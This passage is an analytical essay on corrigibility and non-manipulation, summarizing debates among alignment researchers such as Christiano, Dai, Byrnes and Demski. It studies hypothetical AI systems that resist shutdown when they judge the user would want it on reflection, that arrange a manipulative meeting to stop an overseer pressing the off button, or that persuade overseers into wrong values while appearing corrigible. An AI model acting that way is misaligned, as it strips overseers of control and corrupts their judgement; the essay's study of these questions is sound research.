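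In a comment on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Dai complained that "short-term preferences" seemed to mean something narrow when Christiano argued for safety and something much broader when he argued that his AI could compete with others. Christiano replied that he had meant preferences on reflection. A user can't always tell whether he is in control, so his wish to be in control has to refer to what he would judge if he understood the situation. Dai gives an example in a comment on Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), where he says that an argument from his AI might change his mind, and he might no longer be in control and not realise it.

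The clarification created a new problem. Issa Rice, another commenter, pointed out that the present user and the reflective user would disagree about many things, so an AI that obeys the reflective user will often displease the present one. Dai applied this to the shutdown button. If the AI concludes, rightly or wrongly, that he would on reflection want it to keep running, it will resist his physical attempt to turn it off, so it isn't corrigible in the sense of the 2015 paper.

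Christiano accepted that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that isn't corrigible. He expected a well-calibrated AI that reached this conclusion to be right on average. But he added that people might still want to enforce corrigibility in every case, for robustness. This is a large concession, because enforcing corrigibility requires the special machinery that the act-based agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

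Dai then listed other things the AI could get wrong. It might correctly learn that the user wants corrigibility now, but wrongly predict that he wouldn't want it after more reflection. Or it might base its prediction on a mistaken picture of his mind. Christiano agreed that the AI would still have to be trying to do the right thing, and thought failure was most likely there.

If "on reflection" means after all the thought Hugh could ever give the matter, Christiano's reply assumes much of what it was meant to avoid. To predict whether Hugh's ideal self would endorse a conversation, Arthur has to know what Hugh would conclude after all that thought, which is exactly what Armstrong argued the AI would need to know. It is easy to predict that Hugh wants the machine to stop when he presses the button, but that prediction is about Hugh as he is now, not his ideal self.

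A middle reading avoids most of the trouble. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano calls full reflection on one's values "extreme" and says that someone who judges an AI's action needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more". In his example, an AI chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Long enough reflection would reveal which, but the overseer only has to know as much about the boxes as the AI does. In the same way, Arthur could predict the verdict Hugh would give if he kept his present values and knew everything Arthur expects the meeting with the patients to do to him. Arthur may also know a fact that would change Hugh's mind about the button. Hugh presumably then wants Arthur to tell him and obey whatever he decides.

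Applying this standard requires facts about the plan and a fair knowledge of Hugh, but no theory of his ideal values. It fails when the informed person has no view about how his values should change. Armstrong made this complaint about Christiano's question test in 2018, arguing that it helps little in the case of the billionaire who asks the valet to teach him about charities.

### Knowing the concept and acting on it

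At least one developer, Anthropic, now counts on language models having the kind of judgment that Christiano expected AI systems to learn. Its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on a learned understanding of manipulation than on an exact definition. Under the constitution, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and should appeal to emotions only where this is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign. This test is close to Christiano's question of whether he would want an AI to change his values "unbeknownst to" him. However, the constitution's instructions are not evidence that Claude follows them.

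A model could also understand the concept and fail to act on it. Suppose a language model is running Hugh's drug programme, and someone asks it in a separate conversation whether introducing Hugh to the grateful patients to change his mind would be manipulative. It says yes. When Hugh heads for the shutdown button, it arranges the meeting anyway.

Such a model would support part of Christiano's claim, since it gives the right verdict without anyone having defined manipulation for it. But the verdict doesn't determine what the model does. An act-based agent is supposed to use predicted objections to choose its actions, so a model that merely predicts them when asked is a different kind of system. A better definition of manipulation would probably not fix this.

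In his 2019 post, Hubinger considered how to check that an AI's choices depend on its overseer's preferences. Testers can't try every input, so he wanted an account of corrigibility in terms of a model's internal workings, which an overseer could verify by inspecting the model. One candidate was a model whose objective points to its own representation of what people want. He warned that if the pointer were even slightly off, the model might only appear corrigible. When Dai asked him to define act-based corrigibility, he said he didn't have a definition he was happy with.

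## Dai's honest adviser: persuasion without any intent to manipulate

An act-based agent is supposed to avoid manipulation by predicting what its overseer would object to. In 2018, Dai described an AI that does nothing its overseer would object to but still talks the overseer into the wrong values.

Dai gives this example in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*, replying to Christiano's idea of asking an AI what it is trying to achieve. Without being asked, Dai's AI tells Christiano that he doesn't currently value X, that he probably should according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, and that the matter will soon be relevant. It offers to schedule a time to discuss the main arguments for and against, so that he can decide whether to change his mind.

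The AI means all of this, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives too much weight to some types of argument and too little to others. It also tries to make the arguments as easy to understand as it can, which has the side effect of making them very convincing. The overseer can ask as many questions as he likes, get an honest answer to each, and still end up convinced of a wrong X without noticing a problem. Dai added that X could also be a factual belief or a strategy.

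Suppose X is strict impartiality, the view that a parent owes no more to his own child than to a stranger's, and suppose this view is wrong. The AI overrates arguments from simple general principles and underrates people's reactions to particular cases. It presents the arguments for partiality as fairly as it can, but they look weak.

This AI passes Shah's test of motive because it has no ulterior motive, and Christiano's question test because it volunteers the answer. It also passes the stricter test of whether the overseer would object if he knew everything the AI knows, because the AI doesn't know that it is biased. The overseer would object if he knew about the bias, but somebody could tell him only if they knew how much weight each kind of argument deserves. That takes knowledge of moral philosophy, which nobody can get by inspecting the AI's intentions.

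### Corrigible to which overseer?

Armstrong had asked whether the valet should keep the present billionaire in control or his younger self, and Dai put the same question to Christiano. If corrigibility means deferring to the original overseer, with the beliefs and values he had at the start, there seems to be no basin of attraction, because nothing pushes the AI back towards his original belief once it has convinced him of a wrong X. If corrigibility means deferring to the current overseer, there may be a basin, but the AI can move the basin by changing the overseer.

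Christiano chose the current overseer because only that option allows a basin of attraction. He accepted that the overseer, the AI or anything else in the world could change the overseer's values. He wanted the AI to influence those values in the way the overseer wants, so that people are no worse off than they would be with ordinary reflection. People who must settle a moral question quickly may get it wrong with or without an AI, and he wasn't hoping for an AI that rules out moral error. A corrigible AI could at least follow this reasoning and be careful about irreversible commitments.

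Dai saw two ways the outcome could fall short of ordinary reflection. Small errors in the AI's understanding of how the overseer wants his values to change could compound into a large value drift, and the basin offers no obvious protection against this. Or the overseer may have only a vague idea of how he wants his values to change, in which case the AI's own tendencies would largely determine how they change. With the honest adviser, the first danger is worse than the random walk Armstrong hoped for, because the adviser's bias always favours the same kinds of argument.

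Christiano replied that value drift is not new. He suggested that changes in work, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion may have altered people's values over the last few centuries more than AI will, and in ways people never endorsed. Dai expected AI to have a much greater effect than any other change in communications, since superintelligent AIs would mediate most or all human interaction. Christiano's comparison is a useful check on alarm, but it is hard to assess because the people judging those earlier changes were shaped by them. It is also unclear what counts as drift. In a discussion of *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, one commenter pointed out that what counts as corruption in one ethical system counts as improvement in another.

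A proposal from the Alignment Research Center avoids choosing between the original overseer and the current one. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post gave a rough summary of it, with low confidence. Each action the AI could take would lead to a future version of the person, and the AI takes an action only if these future selves, taken together, like it. For example, an advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants to fill the world with paperclips. The self who saw it would approve, but most of the others, who can ask an honest AI what that world looks like, would hate it, so the AI doesn't show the advertisement.

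This improves on letting the persuaded self judge alone, but somebody has to decide how much each future self counts. In the commenter's example, one experience would make a person care more about cats relative to dogs, and no available experience would do the opposite. If the branches with and without the experience have equal weight, the person's values should move half as far as the experience would move them, and with other weights, more or less. The honest adviser's case is harder because the future selves who never had the conversation may reject X whether it is right or wrong. They can judge a world full of paperclips by asking what it looks like, but no such factual question settles whether a parent may favour his own child.

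### What Dai's word "orthogonal" concedes

Dai considered these open questions independent of making an AI corrigible, so his case doesn't show that corrigibility requires specifying human values. Christiano agreed that people should list the questions separately and thought them much less urgent than corrigibility.

The case does raise a doubt about how much a corrigible AI is worth. After the conversation, the shutdown button still works and the overseer can still correct the AI about almost anything, but he can't correct its mistake about X because he now shares it.

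So calling the problem "orthogonal" probably concedes a little too much. An AI can spread an error to its overseer without resisting correction in any ordinary sense, but an overseer who had absorbed enough of these errors would see little to correct. Dai asked only for an AI as competent in philosophy as in science, technology and persuasion, not for one that never makes moral errors. Christiano traced the likely imbalance between these skills to a more general problem, that AI may be better at tasks with rapid feedback than at tasks without it. Persuasion gets rapid feedback, since an AI can see within minutes whether somebody agrees with it, but it may take centuries to find out whether that person was right to agree.

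### Telling good arguments from persuasive ones

*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly. One approach is to build AIs that are corrigible to their users and hope that enough users care about the answers. While preparing a summary for his newsletter, Shah said he was most optimistic that this approach would "just work". He reasoned that overseers who care about philosophy will worry about value drift, and that if they make this clear to a corrigible AI, it will take care not to corrupt them.

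Dai replied that caution isn't enough if one doesn't know how to be cautious. In a fast-changing world, a corrigible AI may have to ask its overseer about many things it is unsure of, and the questions may corrupt the overseer's values. For example, an AI asking how far to go in relieving animal suffering might have to describe that suffering first, and the description could change the values it was asking about.

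Shah thought such a question would presumably also corrupt a person who came up with it unaided. The overseer could develop a theory of value corruption with the AI's help, and the AI could hold back its risky questions until the theory was finished. Dai preferred two other approaches. The first, which he calls solving metaphilosophy, is to understand philosophical reasoning as well as people understand mathematical reasoning, so that an AI can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The second is to have a powerful AI undo corruption, using idealised humans as a reference point. Shah asked why an overseer and a corrigible AI couldn't work together on either approach.

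They could try, but one of the two partners would be the honest adviser, and if it overrates certain arguments, it will also overrate them when the subject is value corruption. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI probably can't help much unless people have already made progress on it. Without that progress, he asked, how would anyone know whether the AI was helping or pushing them "off the rails"? Philosophy has no counterpart to the experiments scientists can use to check an AI's proposals. Dai also warned that any corruption before an AI adopts the second approach probably won't be undone.

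Shah countered that the relevant question is whether AI would widen the gap between technical and philosophical progress. He expected AIs to have roughly the human profile of abilities, and saw some advantage in the large amount of philosophy available online. He remained optimistic but admitted that he had no good arguments for this, and took his optimism out of the newsletter. His proposal seems better than leaving an overseer to reflect alone with a powerful AI and no plan, but it can't provide the independent check that Dai wanted.

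Dai has since become more pessimistic. In a November 2025 comment on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he said that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems Dai raised with Christiano's training scheme, but Dai wasn't convinced the attempted solutions worked. His first choice is to pause or stop AI development, and making AI better at philosophy is only part of his second choice. One risk he sees in the second plan is that it is much easier to make an AI look philosophically competent than to make it competent. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he also says that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy.

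The following month, in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025), Dai argued that the remedy may interfere with corrigibility. Nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about the question. An AI that was similarly uncertain couldn't be sure that serving people is right. If it were also wiser than they are, it would often have to accept "correction" from people who are wrong about very important matters, and Dai finds it hard to see what would justify or motivate this. Training for alignment might therefore suppress or distort the AI's philosophical reasoning.

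If so, such training could produce the same kind of bias the honest adviser has. The two problems would then no longer be independent, since making an AI more deferential could make it a worse adviser. Dai called the argument a recent realisation and was unsure how much weight to give it. One commenter doubted that the conflict would remain if the work were split between two systems, one that does philosophical research without any sense of itself as an agent and another that simply follows instructions. That might remove the conflict over deference, but the people who read the research would still have to judge its arguments.

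### An adviser with no stake in the answer

Another way to define non-manipulation is by what the AI is optimising for. On this view, an AI manipulates someone if it chooses its words to bring about a particular belief or desire. It may inform people but must be indifferent to what they end up wanting.

Armstrong suggested an early version of this idea. He reasoned that manipulation is about getting preferred outcomes, so designers can prevent at least some kinds of it by specifying outcomes the AI may not aim at, perhaps without even defining who the overseer is. He thought deception was far harder to define, because judging what makes a listener's beliefs more accurate requires a model of the listener, and a lie sometimes gives a person of limited understanding a truer picture.

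Byrnes considers this approach in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He says it fits everyday intuitions well but would make the AI useless for its most important job, which is to work out true and surprising things about the world, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused and thinks hard about how to clear up the confusion. The teacher is optimising the pupil's beliefs and, since beliefs and desires are entangled, to some degree the pupil's desires too. Byrnes doubts that an AI could explain anything new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands.

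One commenter answered that the AI could try to make people understand an argument without trying to make them agree with it. If it found a powerful argument that some other AI was dangerous, it would make sure people understood it. If they still dismissed the argument, even out of prejudice, the AI would do nothing. Another commenter proposed allowing influence only in certain open and short-sighted forms. For example, an AI helping to write the rules for a future model could answer questions without considering how its answers would affect the final text. If it disagreed with a rule, it could leave a note explaining why, but it couldn't frame the whole discussion to get a different rule.

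The first answer removes much of Byrnes's objection, because teachers do distinguish between a pupil who hasn't understood and one who disagrees. But an AI might not be able to apply the distinction in the hardest cases. If it considers an argument conclusive, it will tend to treat disagreement as misunderstanding and keep explaining until the listener gives in. The second answer guards against this somewhat better, but it makes the AI hold back when people most need persuading.

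Neither answer rules out the honest adviser. The AI can be completely indifferent to whether the overseer adopts X and still persuade him to, because its bias affects which arguments seem important to it, not what it is aiming at. A strictly indifferent AI might never bring up X, but if the overseer asked, he would get the same one-sided account. Another of Byrnes's commenters noticed the same weakness in the ideal of the determined teacher. A well-meaning conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand, and he can't tell from the inside whether he is any different from a teacher who is right.

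### Byrnes on counsel, manipulation and free will

Byrnes thinks these definitions all fail for the same reason. People ordinarily picture a person's will as something that causes actions but has no cause of its own. When Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. If Ahmed knows what the button does, they trace the press to his own will. On this picture, any explanation of why someone wants something seems to make him less free, so even a hormone that makes him hungry can seem to manipulate him.

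Every desire has earlier causes, such as biology, upbringing and other people's arguments. Byrnes infers that the better an AI can predict how a person will respond to what it says, the less sense it makes to ask whether the resulting choice is really that person's own. He compares such an AI to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who has no notion of letting the rocks choose.

Byrnes adds that people often choose between the words "counsel" and "manipulation" according to whether they like the influence being described. People who become skilled at influencing others tend to describe their skill in flattering terms. Byrnes points out that nobody would have given *How to Win Friends and Influence People* a title about manipulating people. He fears that an AI with its own goal and a sincere wish not to manipulate would do the same, gradually shifting people's norms towards its goal while regarding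 each step as helpful advice. He is concerned here with AI whose motives loosely resemble human ones, and he declines to say whether the argument applies to language models.

Part of the concept of manipulation can be described without assuming an uncaused will. One commenter described deception as A telling H falsehoods or partial truths, so that H acts on wrong beliefs in a way that serves A's preferences. Byrnes replied that he had only wanted to leave open the possibility that no exact definition exists, and that his case rested mainly on the failure of the proposals he reviewed. That seems a fair statement of how far his argument goes. The commenter's description covers Bob's lie and the slanted photo album, but not the honest adviser, who tells no falsehoods and has no preference that the overseer's mistake would serve.

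Other commenters argued that influence counts as guidance if the person agreed in advance to be changed, as people do when they hire a therapist or a life coach. But another commenter observed that quite a few clients later decide they were manipulated. Someone who consents in this way is predicting that the changes will turn out well, and so is the overseer who accepts the honest adviser's invitation.

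Abram Demski, another researcher, offered what may be the most useful replacement for the word "manipulation". He starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should normally trust their own future opinions. Exceptions include opinions they will form while drunk or after being gaslit. Demski calls a change of mind legitimate if the person can trust it in this way. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in their wishes as legitimate. They could refuse to talk to a manipulative AI for the same reason.

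Demski also sketched a way to train for this. People trust their own slow way of revising their beliefs, but not an AI's faster one. Developers could use records of how people's opinions change over time to train the AI to predict where the slow process would lead, without having to supply correct answers to moral questions. This might correct the honest adviser, because if years of ordinary deliberation would not have led the overseer to X, training would count the AI's confident case for X as a prediction error. But the records have to come from people whom AI has not already influenced, and they are scarce for questions that take a lifetime to settle. Demski expects the full account of legitimacy to be complex "in the same way that human value is complex", which is close to what Armstrong said about corrigibility.

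### Must a general intelligence contain the answer?

The best reason to expect a simpler answer came from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, in the first comment on Byrnes's post. He argues that general intelligence probably works by splitting problems into smaller ones and handing them to parts that can split them further. One part could often do its own job better by taking over another part and making it work on the same subproblem. If the parts did this regularly, the whole system could never finish anything complicated. Since powerful general intelligence is possible, there must be some way for such parts to work together without overwriting each other's goals. Wentworth guesses that most capable minds would come to use the same method, but admits that his argument doesn't show what it is.

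Byrnes doubted that human minds contain such separate parts. He imagined someone who wants to look nice in a wool sweater but has only ten minutes to dry it. A part concerned only with drying would put the sweater in a very hot dryer and shrink it. Byrnes said people avoid this because they keep the larger aim at the back of their minds, much as someone looking at one corner of a painting interprets it in light of the rest. On this view, an AI should likewise keep the supervisor's wishes in mind and drop ideas that would bother him. Wentworth replied that people do get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said they usually notice later and learn from it.

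Another commenter thought Wentworth's point held even for a mind that does one thing at a time. Someone who needs to buy food may influence his later self by setting a reminder, but he doesn't seriously consider making himself vomit so that he will be hungrier later and buy more. This restraint needs explaining whether or not the mind has separate parts.

If Wentworth is right, non-manipulation has a core that doesn't depend on the details of human values, as Arbital had suggested of corrigibility. That would count heavily against the objection in cases where one agent diverts another from a goal it already has, such as the overseer on her way to the shutdown button. It would help less with the honest adviser, because the parts of a mind serve a larger goal that determines what each should do, whereas the adviser's overseer has no such fixed goal and is still working out whether to value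 X. Byrnes made a similar point about an earlier proposal that an AI might learn to protect people's goals by first learning to protect its own. An AI that wants paperclips has a simple reason to keep wanting them. People who object to manipulation often care about how they discover what they want, and a paperclip maximiser has no comparable preference to learn from.
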